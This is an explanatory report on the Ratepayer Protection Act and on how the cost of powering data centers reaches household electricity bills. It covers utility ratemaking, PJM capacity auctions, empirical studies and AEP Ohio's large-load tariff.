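# The Ratepayer Protection Act: Congress and the cost of powering data centers in 2026

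## How electricity costs are shared, and why data centers raise the question

On 24 June 2026 the Energy Subcommittee of the US House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) by voice vote, Portuondo (2026) reported in *House Committee Sets Vote On Data Center, Grid Bills*. The bipartisan bill is meant to keep the cost of powering large data centers off household electricity bills. It would require states to consider such a rule but not to adopt one. The House passed it 417–3 on 16 September, CBS News reported in *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026). On 3 December President Trump signed a different law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which requires new AI data centers to cover the electricity costs they add, according to the Associated Press in *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting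 energy costs and project delays* (2026).

A data center is a building that houses computer servers, storage and network equipment. Roughly half of its electricity runs the computers and about 40 percent cools them, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. Some data centers have their own power plants, but most buy electricity from the local utility, which supplies them from the same mix of plants and over the same lines as households. Customers share the cost of this equipment, and members of Congress disagreed about how much each should pay.

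### What a power bill pays for

A household's electricity bill covers the cost of three physical systems. Power plants generate the electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it to homes and most businesses. The retail rate combines these costs with any others the regulator approves, such as bill assistance for poor households or environmental programs.

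A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a customer draws electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount used over time, so a 500 MW data center running at full power for one hour uses 500 MWh. Fuel costs depend on energy, while the cost of plants and wires depends mostly on power, because the system has to be big enough for the few hours of the year when demand is highest. These are typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. Lawson and colleagues note that the existing US system has spare capacity in most other hours.

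In some states, a single utility owns both the power plants and the wires. In others, state and federal policy changes in the late twentieth century opened generation to competition, and utilities buy power on a wholesale market while keeping their monopoly over delivery. The market operator accepts plants' offers from lowest to highest price until supply meets demand, and every accepted plant receives the price of the last offer accepted. Extra demand can therefore raise the price of every megawatt-hour, including those that households were already buying.

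### From a utility's total cost to a customer's rate

A monopoly free to name its own price could charge far more than its costs, so a regulator decides how much the utility may collect. The amount is known as the revenue requirement. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review supported by Google.org, describe the usual calculation. The regulator starts from the rate base, which is the value of the plants, lines and substations in service minus accumulated depreciation. It multiplies the rate base by an approved rate of return and adds operating expenses such as fuel, maintenance and taxes. The utility also recovers the original investment bit by bit, through a yearly depreciation charge:

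revenue requirement = (rate base × rate of return) + operating expenses + depreciation

For example, a utility with a rate base of $10 billion and an approved return of 7 percent would be allowed a return of $700 million a year. If expenses and depreciation add $1.8 billion, the utility must collect $2.5 billion a year. The formula also gives an investor-owned utility a reason to build, because its profit comes from the return on its rate base. When it buys power from someone else, it usually passes the cost on to customers without earning a return.

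Dividing the $2.5 billion among customers takes more judgment. The standard procedure is cost-of-service analysis, described in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy E3 with funding from the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. Analysts first sort each cost by function: generation, transmission, distribution, or customer service. They then sort the costs by what drives them. Fuel costs rise with the energy people use, power plants have to be large enough to meet peak demand, and metering and billing costs depend on the number of accounts.

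Analysts then divide each category of costs among the customer classes (residential, commercial, industrial and agricultural) using a measure suited to that category, such as each class's energy use, its demand at the hour when the whole system peaks, its own highest demand, or its number of customers. Suppose households use 35 percent of the year's energy but account for 45 percent of demand at the system peak, because they all turn on their air conditioners at once. They would bear 35 percent of the fuel costs and 45 percent of the costs tied to the peak. Rate design turns these shares into prices. A household typically pays a fixed monthly charge and a price per kilowatt-hour; a larger business also pays a demand charge, based on the most power it draws.

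The utility has to defend all of this in a rate case, a formal proceeding before its regulator where consumer advocates, industrial customers and environmental groups can challenge the figures. Rates then typically stay in place for a few years. If one customer class grows very fast in the meantime, the cost shares become outdated, so Beer and colleagues want regulators to redo the allocation more often. Another difficulty, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, is that the utility knows much more about its own costs than the regulator does, and even more than its customers' advocates do.

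The costs of shared equipment are the hardest to assign. If a utility builds a substation for one data center, it is clear who should pay. But a data center's arrival may prompt a high-voltage line that other customers will use too, and the utility can classify the line as a reliability upgrade and spread its cost across all customers. Rivera Rivota and colleagues summarize the case of the industry's critics, who regard this as a main way data center costs reach households. Beer and colleagues accept that such risks are real but think regulators have the tools to manage them.

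### Who sets the rates

The federal government and the states split authority over electricity prices. The Federal Power Act of 1935 put the federal government in charge of interstate transmission and interstate wholesale sales (sales to a buyer that will resell the power), and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) now regulates both. States have most of the authority over retail rates, local distribution, and the choice and siting of power plants, as the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026) explains. Data centers, however much power they use, buy it for themselves and not for resale. According to the law firm Pillsbury, states have therefore overseen them as retail customers for decades, as they have steel mills and refineries.

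Retail electricity bills combine costs regulated by federal and state authorities. FERC sets transmission rates, which utilities generally pass directly on to retail customers, so a state commission can control only part of the retail rate it approves. The main exception is Texas, where most of the state is covered by a grid that does not exchange power with its neighbors and is outside FERC's authority over rates.

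Within a state, who regulates a utility's rates depends on who owns the utility. Investor-owned utilities are private companies with a local monopoly, and a state utility commission approves their retail rates and the profit they may earn. Cities and other local governments own public utilities and usually oversee the rates themselves. Electric cooperatives, most of them rural, belong to their customers, who set rates directly or through an elected board. State commissions generally do not regulate public or cooperative utilities.

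### How much power data centers use

US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 million megawatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the national total, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). That is an average draw of about 22,000 MW. The estimate is based on shipments of servers and chips and on assumptions about how heavily they are used, and it excludes cryptocurrency mining. EPRI, an industry research institute, similarly estimates the current share at 4 to 5 percent in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026).

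S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives a figure that looks larger, about 64,400 MW of grid power supplied to data centers in 2025, up 25 percent in a year. It covers a later year and includes cryptocurrency mining. It also measures power, and converting power into annual energy requires assuming how fully data centers use their connections. Smith and colleagues put that usage at around 50 percent but caution that good data are scarce.

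The Berkeley researchers' central projection is that data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. The range is wide because the total depends heavily on how many AI chips companies install and how much they use them.

Data centers cluster, so their share of national electricity use is a poor guide to their share at any one utility. Lawson and colleagues report that 15 states accounted for 80 percent of data centers' electricity use, and that Virginia was the only state where data centers used more than a fifth of the supply. Individual sites can also be very large. McHale and Wiseman (2026), in *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers*, calculate that a 200 MW facility running at an average of half its capacity uses more electricity than 80,000 households. Meta's planned Hyperion campus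 would need 5,000 MW, more than all the power plants in New Hampshire can produce.

### What one large customer does to everyone else's bill

The imaginary utility from the earlier example must collect $2.5 billion a year. If its customers have a combined demand of 5,000 MW, each megawatt costs $500,000 a year. A 500 MW data center then joins, and the regulator charges all customers the same average rate per megawatt. The effect on the other customers depends on the data center's incremental cost, which is the extra cost to the utility of serving it. The table shows two possibilities.

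| | Serving the data center adds $400 million a year | Serving the data center adds $200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Average cost per MW, over 5,500 MW | $527,300 | $490,900 |
| Data center pays | $264 million | $245 million |
| Other customers pay | $2,636 million | $2,455 million |
| Change in other customers' bills | up about 5.5% | down about 1.8% |

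If the data center adds $400 million of cost but pays only $264 million, the other customers' bills rise to cover the remaining $136 million. This is called a cost shift. If it adds $200 million and pays $245 million, the surplus of about $45 million helps pay for plants and wires that the other customers would have paid for alone.

Under a uniform rate, other customers break even if the data center adds $250 million in costs, because that works out to $500,000 per megawatt, the utility's existing average. Let C be the existing total cost and Q the existing demand, and let c and q be the amounts the data center adds. The new average cost, (C + c) / (Q + q), is higher than the old average, C / Q, exactly when c / q is greater than C / Q. Other customers therefore lose when the data center's added cost per megawatt is above the existing average, and gain when it is below. Rivera Rivota and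 colleagues give the same condition in words and add that the gains also depend on regulators allocating costs properly among customer classes.

Whether a real utility's cost is closer to $200 million or $400 million depends largely on how much it has to build. If it has spare plants and lines, it can serve the data center for little more than the cost of fuel. It also needs less new equipment if the data center can cut its use in peak hours by pausing work or switching to backup generators. But a utility with no spare capacity must build at today's higher prices. Its existing average cost is low because it includes old plants that customers have largely paid off, so the cost of serving a new customer is more likely to exceed that average.

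State commissions have traditionally welcomed large new customers, assuming that more sales would spread fixed costs more thinly. McHale and Wiseman argue that data centers strain this assumption. Earlier industrial customers were smaller and had more varied needs, so they fit around existing demand, while many data centers need very large amounts of power at all hours. McHale and Wiseman cite Georgia Power, where large customers account for about 80 percent of planned new capacity. But a customer that draws power around the clock also helps pay for equipment that would otherwise sit partly idle at night, which Beer and colleagues count as a major benefit of serving data centers.

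Instead of using the single average rate in the example, a regulator could charge the data center the full $400 million. Other customers would still pay $2.5 billion, and no cost would shift to them. A large-load tariff, a published set of rates and terms for very large customers only, can work this way, and the bill rested on the same principle. But if the regulator also applied this rule in the cheaper case, the data center would pay exactly its $200 million, and other customers would lose the 1.8 percent saving. The regulator must also decide which costs are incremental, which means judging what the utility would have built if the data center had gone elsewhere.

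### Capacity markets and stranded costs

A data center that pays its own bill in full can still raise power prices for its neighbors, for example through a capacity market. In such a market, a grid operator pays power plants to be available in a future year, separately from paying for the electricity they produce. The operator forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve margin and holds an auction to secure that much capacity. Utilities pay for the capacity and recover the cost from their customers. A higher forecast can raise the price of all the capacity in the auction, including capacity from plants that have been running for decades. The largest US grid operator, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its July 2024 auction cleared at $269.92 per megawatt per day in most of the region, almost ten times the previous price, according to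 the Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025). At that price, a megawatt of capacity costs about $98,500 a year, up from about $10,600. The July 2026 auction reached the $325 cap approved by federal regulators and still left PJM 6,800 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to S&P Global's *Grid operator PJM juggles reforms as power auction results hit price cap* (2026). Whether the effect on households is a cost shift depends partly on how the term is defined. Beer and colleagues hold that a customer should cover its "broader system impacts", but also that higher rates are not in themselves evidence of a shift. Someone who counts the price increase for everyone else as part of the data center's incremental cost will find a shift where Beer and colleagues may not.

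The other danger is that the customer leaves early or never arrives. A power plant or transmission line may last 40 or 50 years, while the service contracts in large-load tariffs often run for 5 to 15. The unpaid cost of equipment built for a departed customer is called a stranded cost. Suppose that $300 million of the $400 million in the example repays the cost of new plants and lines, and the other $100 million buys fuel. If the data center shuts down, the utility saves the fuel, but the $300 million is still due every year. If the regulator lets the utility recover all of it, the remaining customers would pay $2.8 billion, 12 percent more than before the data center came. Customers are most exposed where one utility owns everything, because it can recover approved costs through its rates; in competitive markets, the private owners of power plants carry more of the risk. Unreliable forecasts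 add to the danger. McHale and Wiseman note that a developer may consider several sites for one project, so planners can count the same data center more than once. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity due in the next year or two will open on time. A utility can protect its other customers by contract, with a minimum monthly payment, a fee for leaving early, or financial assurance, which is a deposit, guarantee or letter of credit that backs the customer's promise to pay. It has to secure those terms before it builds, while the data center still needs the connection.

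## What studies find about data centers and household bills

The Act assumes that data centers raise other customers' electricity bills. Evidence through 2024 suggests the opposite for the country as a whole, since average prices tended to fall in states where demand grew. Evidence of increases comes mainly from forecasts and from the capacity auctions that PJM has held since July 2024. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because studies of past retail prices cover years when most grids had spare capacity, while the auctions show what extra demand costs once a grid runs short.

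### Retail prices through 2024

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared price trends across the states. It considered growth in customer demand alongside natural gas prices, storms, wildfires and state renewable-energy rules. From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where it shrank, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The link with demand was among the most stable regression results.

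This is a correlation, and it covers all growth in demand, whether from data centers, factories or electric cars. Prices could also be affecting demand, since a company that uses a lot of electricity has good reason to build where it expects power to stay cheap.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to get around that problem. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, which electric utilities largely fund, and Bistline works at the climate software company Watershed. They looked for what economists call an instrument, in this case something that influenced where companies built data centers but had no other connection with recent electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan had laid out in each state. Fiber-optic cables often follow highways. The researchers used this highway length to isolate the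 part of data center growth unrelated to expected power prices, then estimated how that part affected what households paid per unit of electricity.

One study estimates that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 percent. Between 2019 and 2024, the average residential customer lived in a state where capacity grew 160 percent, which implies prices about 6 percent lower than they would have been without that growth. The raw figures loosely fit this estimate. Virginia, where data centers use the largest share of electricity, had price increases close to the national average, while California had the largest increases and little data center growth relative to its demand.

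The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of data center growth. Its F-statistic, a measure of predictive strength, is 7.8, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Watten and colleagues therefore used a test designed for weak predictors, and it still rejected a price increase. A harder objection is that the method assumes planned highways affected electricity prices only through data centers, after accounting for each state's population and economic output. Large states have more planned highway but also tend to have more land for cheap wind and solar power. If that land held their prices down, the researchers would have wrongly attributed the effect to data centers.

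Watten and colleagues also looked for signs that households subsidize businesses. Within a given state, a 10 percent rise in commercial and industrial electricity sales was associated with a drop of about 1 percent in the price households paid per kilowatt-hour. This is again only a correlation, but it is evidence against a widespread subsidy in those years. A cost shift at one utility may still not show up in a state average.

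The technology trade group NetChoice has cited the paper to support the industry's assurance that data centers will not raise household bills. However, the paper's data end in 2024, while the assurance is about future bills.

### When new demand stops lowering prices

Watten and colleagues attribute their result partly to fixed costs being spread over more sales. For much of the period, new power plants also cost less per unit of electricity than the existing fleet. In their model, a lasting increase in demand lowers the average price as long as the cost of generating one more megawatt-hour, plus the cost of the capacity needed to supply it reliably, is below the current average price. They believe this condition held almost everywhere in the years they studied. It is close to the break-even condition in the earlier 500 MW data center example.

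But this holds only if utilities can build what they need, and Watten and colleagues caution that supply constraints could reverse their finding. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* cites backlogs for gas turbines and shortages of transformers. At the end of 2024, the AI construction boom was in its early stages, the grid had excess capacity, and gas was cheap. Stranded costs could also eliminate the benefit if data center demand later collapsed.

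PJM already has trouble adding supply. Only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity cleared its July 2026 auction, Power Magazine reported, although forecast peak demand had risen by about 2,000 MW since the previous auction. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes the reluctance to invest to uncertainty about how many data centers will appear and how PJM will change its market rules.

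The effect on bills also depends on market design. Where one utility owns the power plants, customers pay roughly what each plant costs, so an expensive new plant raises the average only by its share of the total. In PJM, by contrast, a shortage in the capacity auction raises the price of all capacity. Canary Media reported that data center growth was not yet directly raising costs in most of the country, but that bills in PJM already reflected the cost of capacity for future data centers.

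### Capacity prices in PJM

The most detailed estimates for PJM come from Monitoring Analytics, its independent market monitor. The firm compares what each auction cost with what it would have cost if the demand forecast had excluded data centers. The table shows the results by delivery year, which runs from June to May.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Data center demand in the forecast | Total capacity charges | Part due to data centers |
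|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The prices are from the New Jersey investigation. The demand figures and the latest data center estimate are from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) for July, which attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all charges in the last four auctions, to data centers. The $7.3 billion for 2026/27 is that total minus the amounts for the other three years.

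Forecast data center demand almost tripled over the four auctions, but the cost attributed to it fell, probably because of the price cap PJM introduced for the 2026/27 auction. Once the price reaches the cap, further demand cannot raise it and instead leads to a shortage of capacity. The lower cost therefore does not mean that the pressure from data centers has eased.

Households will pay only part of the $6.3 billion for 2028/29, because data centers pay for capacity too. At $325 per megawatt per day, their 21,470 MW would cost about $2.5 billion a year, leaving about $3.8 billion for all other customers. Those customers need roughly 120,000 MW, so their share comes to about $32,000 per megawatt per year. By this rough calculation, a household that draws 2.5 kilowatts when the whole system peaks would pay $6 to $7 more a month because of data centers. Many households will pay less. PJM (2026)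 noted when it announced the result that the $16.4 billion overstates the cost to customers, because some utilities own their plants or have bought capacity under separate contracts and so do not pay the auction price.

Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for facilities that developers had not yet built, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. If some of them never open, other customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone the auction planned for December until it removed data centers from the forecast. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. Those that cannot would buy capacity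 in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, Utility Dive reported in July.

Others put more of the blame on PJM. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure and energy, reconstructs the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. It estimates that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and it regards the auction's design as the main reason that bills in the region have risen by about 20 percent. This does not refute the monitor's estimate, which is of what customers would have saved under PJM's existing rules if the data centers were not there. Boswall and colleagues estimate the savings from changing the rules with the data centers still in place. Both savings are in the billions, and they could largely overlap.

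The largest projection now looks too high, at least for the near term. *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, from the environmental group NRDC, estimated that data centers would cost PJM customers another $163 billion through 2033, and an average family about $70 a month by 2028. That total averages $27 billion a year over six delivery years. But the auctions for the first two of those years cost $16.4 billion each, including the capacity PJM would have needed without data centers. At the capped price, the household in the example above would pay only about $25 a month for all its capacity. The cap covers just one more auction, and prices could rise a lot after that.

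### Connections and new transmission lines

Capacity prices affect every customer in the market, whichever data center caused the increase, but the cost of a particular line or substation is easier to trace. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, searched utilities' filings for projects whose only purpose was to connect data centers to the transmission grid. It found $4.3 billion worth approved in 2024 in Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia (*New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs*, 2025). Many of the connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each, and some include transformers on the data center's own property, according to the group's *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*.

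Utilities typically spread these costs across all their customers. Mike Jacobs, who wrote the analysis, blames a "regulatory gap" in the oversight of local transmission, Utility Dive reported. He wants regulators to assign the cost to the data center or to a suitable class of customers. His analysis describes the clearest case of a cost shift in the evidence, because the equipment would not exist without the data center and serves no one else.

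Customers repay the $4.3 billion construction cost over decades, so the yearly cost is smaller than the total suggests. The $6.3 billion in capacity charges, by contrast, is due in a single year. With a 40-year life and the 7 percent return from the earlier example, $4.3 billion of new equipment would add about $410 million to bills in its first year and less in each year after. Data centers would pay part of that through their own rates. The yearly cost would grow, though, if utilities approved a similar amount of construction every year, and Jacobs expected 2025 to look much like 2024.

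Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents residential customers, complained to FERC in 2026 that PJM was charging Marylanders for shared regional transmission lines that data centers in other states had made necessary. It said this would cost the state's homeowners $1.6 billion over ten years, according to Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026). That figure is one party's allegation, and the lines may also improve reliability in Maryland.

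*Don't Blame the Data Centers* examines how data centers in California affect local power prices and how that effect can lead to a need for new transmission lines. When a line is full, the grid operator has to run more expensive plants on the far side of it, which raises the price there. The paper compares places on the grid before and after a data center began operating with similar places that had none. This congestion added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the local wholesale price in the year after the first data center arrived, and an average of $1.45 across all data center openings. These amounts are small, about a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, but persistent congestion can eventually justify a long-distance line that costs billions of dollars.

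### A forecast for Texas

Few studies estimate both the cost of new lines and the effect on wholesale prices. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does so for Texas, which has no capacity market. There, a shortage raises the price of electricity itself. The researchers, from Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal energy laboratory, modeled what would happen if developers completed all 371 data center projects announced in the state. These projects would draw up to 38,900 MW by 2030, on a grid where existing demand ranges from about 35,000 to 85,000 MW at the height of summer.

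The researchers calculated the cheapest combination of power plants, batteries and transmission lines that could serve the new load. They then checked which lines would need reinforcement to withstand the failure of any single line, and traced the costs to households. In their main case, which uses 2023 weather, residential electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October. A household that uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours in a summer month would pay about $20 more.

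Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the other 32 percent. If data centers paid for every new line, the same household's increase would fall from about $20 to $13.50. Even a strict rule would leave most of the increase in place if it covered only the cost of grid upgrades.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues placed the same 5,000 MW of demand at six locations in turn, and the results show why the two costs need different remedies. Without new equipment, the grid near Houston failed to deliver 34.5 gigawatt-hours over the season, while the shortfall at Childress, in a remote part of northwest Texas, was more than 500 times as large. The investment needed to serve the load ranged from $137 million a year at Austin to $252 million at Childress. But once the model had added the necessary plants and lines, the average wholesale price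 across the state rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour wherever the load was. Charging data centers for upgrades would therefore encourage them to choose places that are cheap to connect, but it would do little about the price increase that comes from using more electricity.

Building power plants next to data centers would do more to limit the increase in residential rates. The main case allows new gas plants only where gas plants already exist. When the researchers also allowed them at the data centers' locations, the residential increase fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices rose less. The transmission charge hardly changed because the grid still needed substantial reinforcement. The advantage depends on construction costs. When the researchers assumed that plants at the new locations cost 25 percent more to build, the cheapest plan again relied heavily on transmission.

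The residential increase also depends on how costs are allocated. When Zhou and colleagues excluded data centers from the customers who share transmission costs, the increase rose to 1.87 cents.

The forecast is uncertain, partly because many of the announced projects may never open. With only half of the planned load, the wholesale part of the increase would fall by less than half, from 1.12 cents to 0.71 cents. The total increase also varied with the weather, from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which of five past years the researchers used.

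### Other causes of higher bills

Electricity prices were rising before data centers became a political issue. Watten and colleagues report that average US rates grew 5.2 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than the 5.8 percent annual rise in core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy. After inflation, electricity did not become more expensive for the average customer. The increases were largest in the Northeast and on the West Coast. California's average price rose nearly 40 percent, mainly because of wildfire costs.

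The average wholesale price of energy in PJM rose by 50.4 percent in 2025, from $33.74 to $50.73 per megawatt-hour, and fuel and other consumables made up the largest part of the increase, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*.

Wholesale power in PJM kept getting more expensive in 2026, costing $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of the year, up from $76.16 a year earlier, according to the monitor's July figures. Energy accounted for 61 percent of the increase, capacity for 34 percent and transmission for 3 percent. Winter weather was a large part of the cause. Power cost $191 per megawatt-hour in January, about twice as much as in December, and January made up a third of the half-year's total. Winter Storm Fern struck late that month, and power companies reported buying almost 85 million MMBtu of natural gas (an MMBtu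 is a standard unit of heat) for the eight days from 24 January, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) for August.

The monitor calculates that data centers' effect on capacity prices added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026, which would otherwise have been $103.40. That effect explains at most 29 percent of the increase from a year earlier, and less if data centers were already raising capacity prices then. Utility Dive (2026) reported that the effect through July was $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of the wholesale price.

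The monitor's calculation leaves out any effect of data centers on energy prices and transmission costs, and Bowring says data centers have raised both. Total electricity use in PJM grew by only 2.5 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so rising demand is unlikely to have caused most of the 48 percent rise in energy costs. But when supply is tight, a little extra demand can force the grid operator to use much more expensive plants, so the full contribution of data centers is probably higher than 9 percent. No one has yet published a comparable estimate of how much higher.

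## State rules and the company pledge before the bill

By June 2026, when the House subcommittee took up the bill, regulators in most states had approved or were considering special terms for very large electricity customers. Once approved, these terms bind the customers they cover. Seven technology companies had also made a voluntary pledge to the White House to pay for the power their data centers need.

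### The spread of large-load tariffs

Most of the state terms are large-load tariffs. In *What is a Large-Load Tariff?*, the Smart Electric Power Alliance, a nonprofit that works with utilities, counted 104 such tariffs and related service rules in 37 states as of 30 June 2026. That total includes proposals, so fewer than 37 states may have a tariff in force. The alliance shares a database of tariffs with the NC Clean Energy Technology Center. In March it had 77 entries, of which regulators had approved 51 and were still considering 26, according to the center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*.

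State regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, Utility Dive reported. About half of the tariffs and rules in the June count start at a threshold between 50 and 150 MW.

Some utilities write the same terms into private contracts with individual data centers instead. According to the Smart Electric Power Alliance, the advantage of a tariff is that it is public and the same for everyone. Other customers can read it and challenge it before the commission, which they cannot easily do with a confidential contract.

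### The usual terms

The terms mostly guard against stranded costs. A minimum monthly payment makes the customer pay for most of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less. In the earlier example, the utility spends $300 million a year on new plants and lines for a 500 MW data center. Suppose the rate recovers that sum only when the data center draws the full 500 MW, but it draws just 300 MW. Without a minimum, it pays $180 million and leaves $120 million for others to cover. If the tariff bills it for at least 85 percent of its reserved capacity, it pays $255 million and leaves $45 million.

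A minimum contract length keeps those payments coming long enough to cover much of the cost of the new equipment. Exit fees and collateral protect the utility if the customer leaves early or goes bankrupt. Because a data center fills with servers gradually, many tariffs let the commitment grow over the first few years.

Some utilities also put large customers in their own rate class. When data centers share a class with factories, the class's average rate can hide a cost shift between them, and a factory may help pay for a substation that only a data center needed. With a separate class, the regulator can calculate the cost of serving data centers as a group and set their rates accordingly.

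### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, stopped accepting new data centers in March 2023. It said it needed time to study how a possible 30,000 MW of extra demand would affect its transmission system, according to the law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*. In May 2024 it asked the state utility commission for a data center tariff.

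Two groups of parties to the case filed competing settlements that October. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the Data Center Coalition signed one, along with a manufacturers' group and several energy suppliers. AEP Ohio signed the other with the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers. The commission adopted the second settlement on 9 July 2025 and told AEP Ohio to end its moratorium (PUCO, 2025). The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) also lists Meta among the companies that opposed the adopted settlement, and claims that the rejected one would have put more costs on household bills, though this is one side's view.

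The tariff took effect on 23 July 2025 and covers new data centers of 25 MW or more, as well as expansions of that size. These are its main terms, from AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*:

| Stage | What the customer must do |
|---|---|
| Request for service | Control a specific site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study of the planned load |
| Before service begins | Repay all construction costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months |
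| Signing the contract | Provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of all minimum charges over the full term, unless it has strong credit and ample cash |
| First years of service (up to four) | Commit to at least 50, 65, 80 and then 90 percent of its contract capacity |
| Next eight years | Pay a monthly minimum based on up to 85 percent of its contract capacity |
| Leaving early | Pay three years of minimum charges, an option that opens five years after the build-up period |

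The 85 percent figure, up from 65 percent under the previous tariff, applies in full only to sites with a contract capacity of about 117 MW or more. A customer just over the 25 MW threshold must pay for at least 15 MW, or 60 percent. Above 75 MW, the minimum is 57.5 MW plus each megawatt of contract capacity beyond 75, until it reaches the 85 percent cap. If 85 percent of the customer's highest demand in the past 11 months exceeds this minimum, the customer pays for that amount instead.

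The collateral rule is probably the harshest term for a small developer. If a large data center's minimum charges are $50 million a year at full size, they add up to about $540 million over twelve years with the slowest build-up the tariff allows. The developer then has to post about $270 million in collateral when it signs. To be exempt, it would need a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and more than $2.7 billion in cash. Few developers have that much cash, though the largest technology companies do. A financial sponsor that meets both requirements can co-sign the contract.

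A customer has little chance to save money by leaving early. With a four-year build-up, the contract runs for twelve years, and the customer can first leave after the ninth. It then owes an exit fee of 36 months of minimum charges, the same amount it would have owed by staying until the end.

AEP Ohio adds together the demand of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid these terms by splitting one campus into several 24 MW sites. A customer that reserved too much capacity can transfer up to a quarter of it to another data center but may not sell it at a profit.

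Other customers still carry some risk. If a transmission line lasts 40 years and the utility recovers its cost in equal yearly amounts, customers will have repaid only 30 percent of the original investment after twelve years. A data center that leaves at that point owes nothing more. The tariff also covers only the cost of delivering power, because competing suppliers sell the electricity itself in Ohio, so it does not protect household bills from the increases in PJM's capacity prices.

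### Withdrawn requests and a court challenge

The tariff's clearest effect so far has been to shrink AEP Ohio's waiting list. Before the tariff, 50 customers wanted a total of 30,000 MW, about three times New York City's peak demand. A year later the total had fallen by more than 80 percent, to 5,600 MW, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*.

Developers paid for studies of only about 13,000 MW of the power they had requested, according to the Highland County Press' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working*. The fee was at most $100,000, which is small for a project that costs billions of dollars, so many of those who didn't pay were probably not serious or had no site. More than half of the remaining demand disappeared when AEP Ohio offered contracts. The company says the tariff was designed to filter out speculative projects.

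Some of the fall may reflect an inflated starting figure, as Ohio manufacturers contend. In a separate review of AEP Ohio's transmission charges, the commission's staff found that the company had overstated its forecasts by counting some data center growth twice, according to the Scioto Post's *PUCO Staff Confirms AEP Overstated Load Forecasts*. But inflated requests are part of the problem the tariff is meant to solve.

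Even a paid study predicted future demand poorly. In September 2025, AEP, the utility's parent company, gave PJM a forecast of about 11,100 MW, which it calculated by multiplying the 13,000 MW under study by 85 percent, the share that customers would have to pay for (AEP, 2025). That was twice the amount that later remained. AEP expected this demand to start in 2031, so it should not have affected the capacity auctions held so far. Forecasts based on signed contracts could still save customers money in later auctions.

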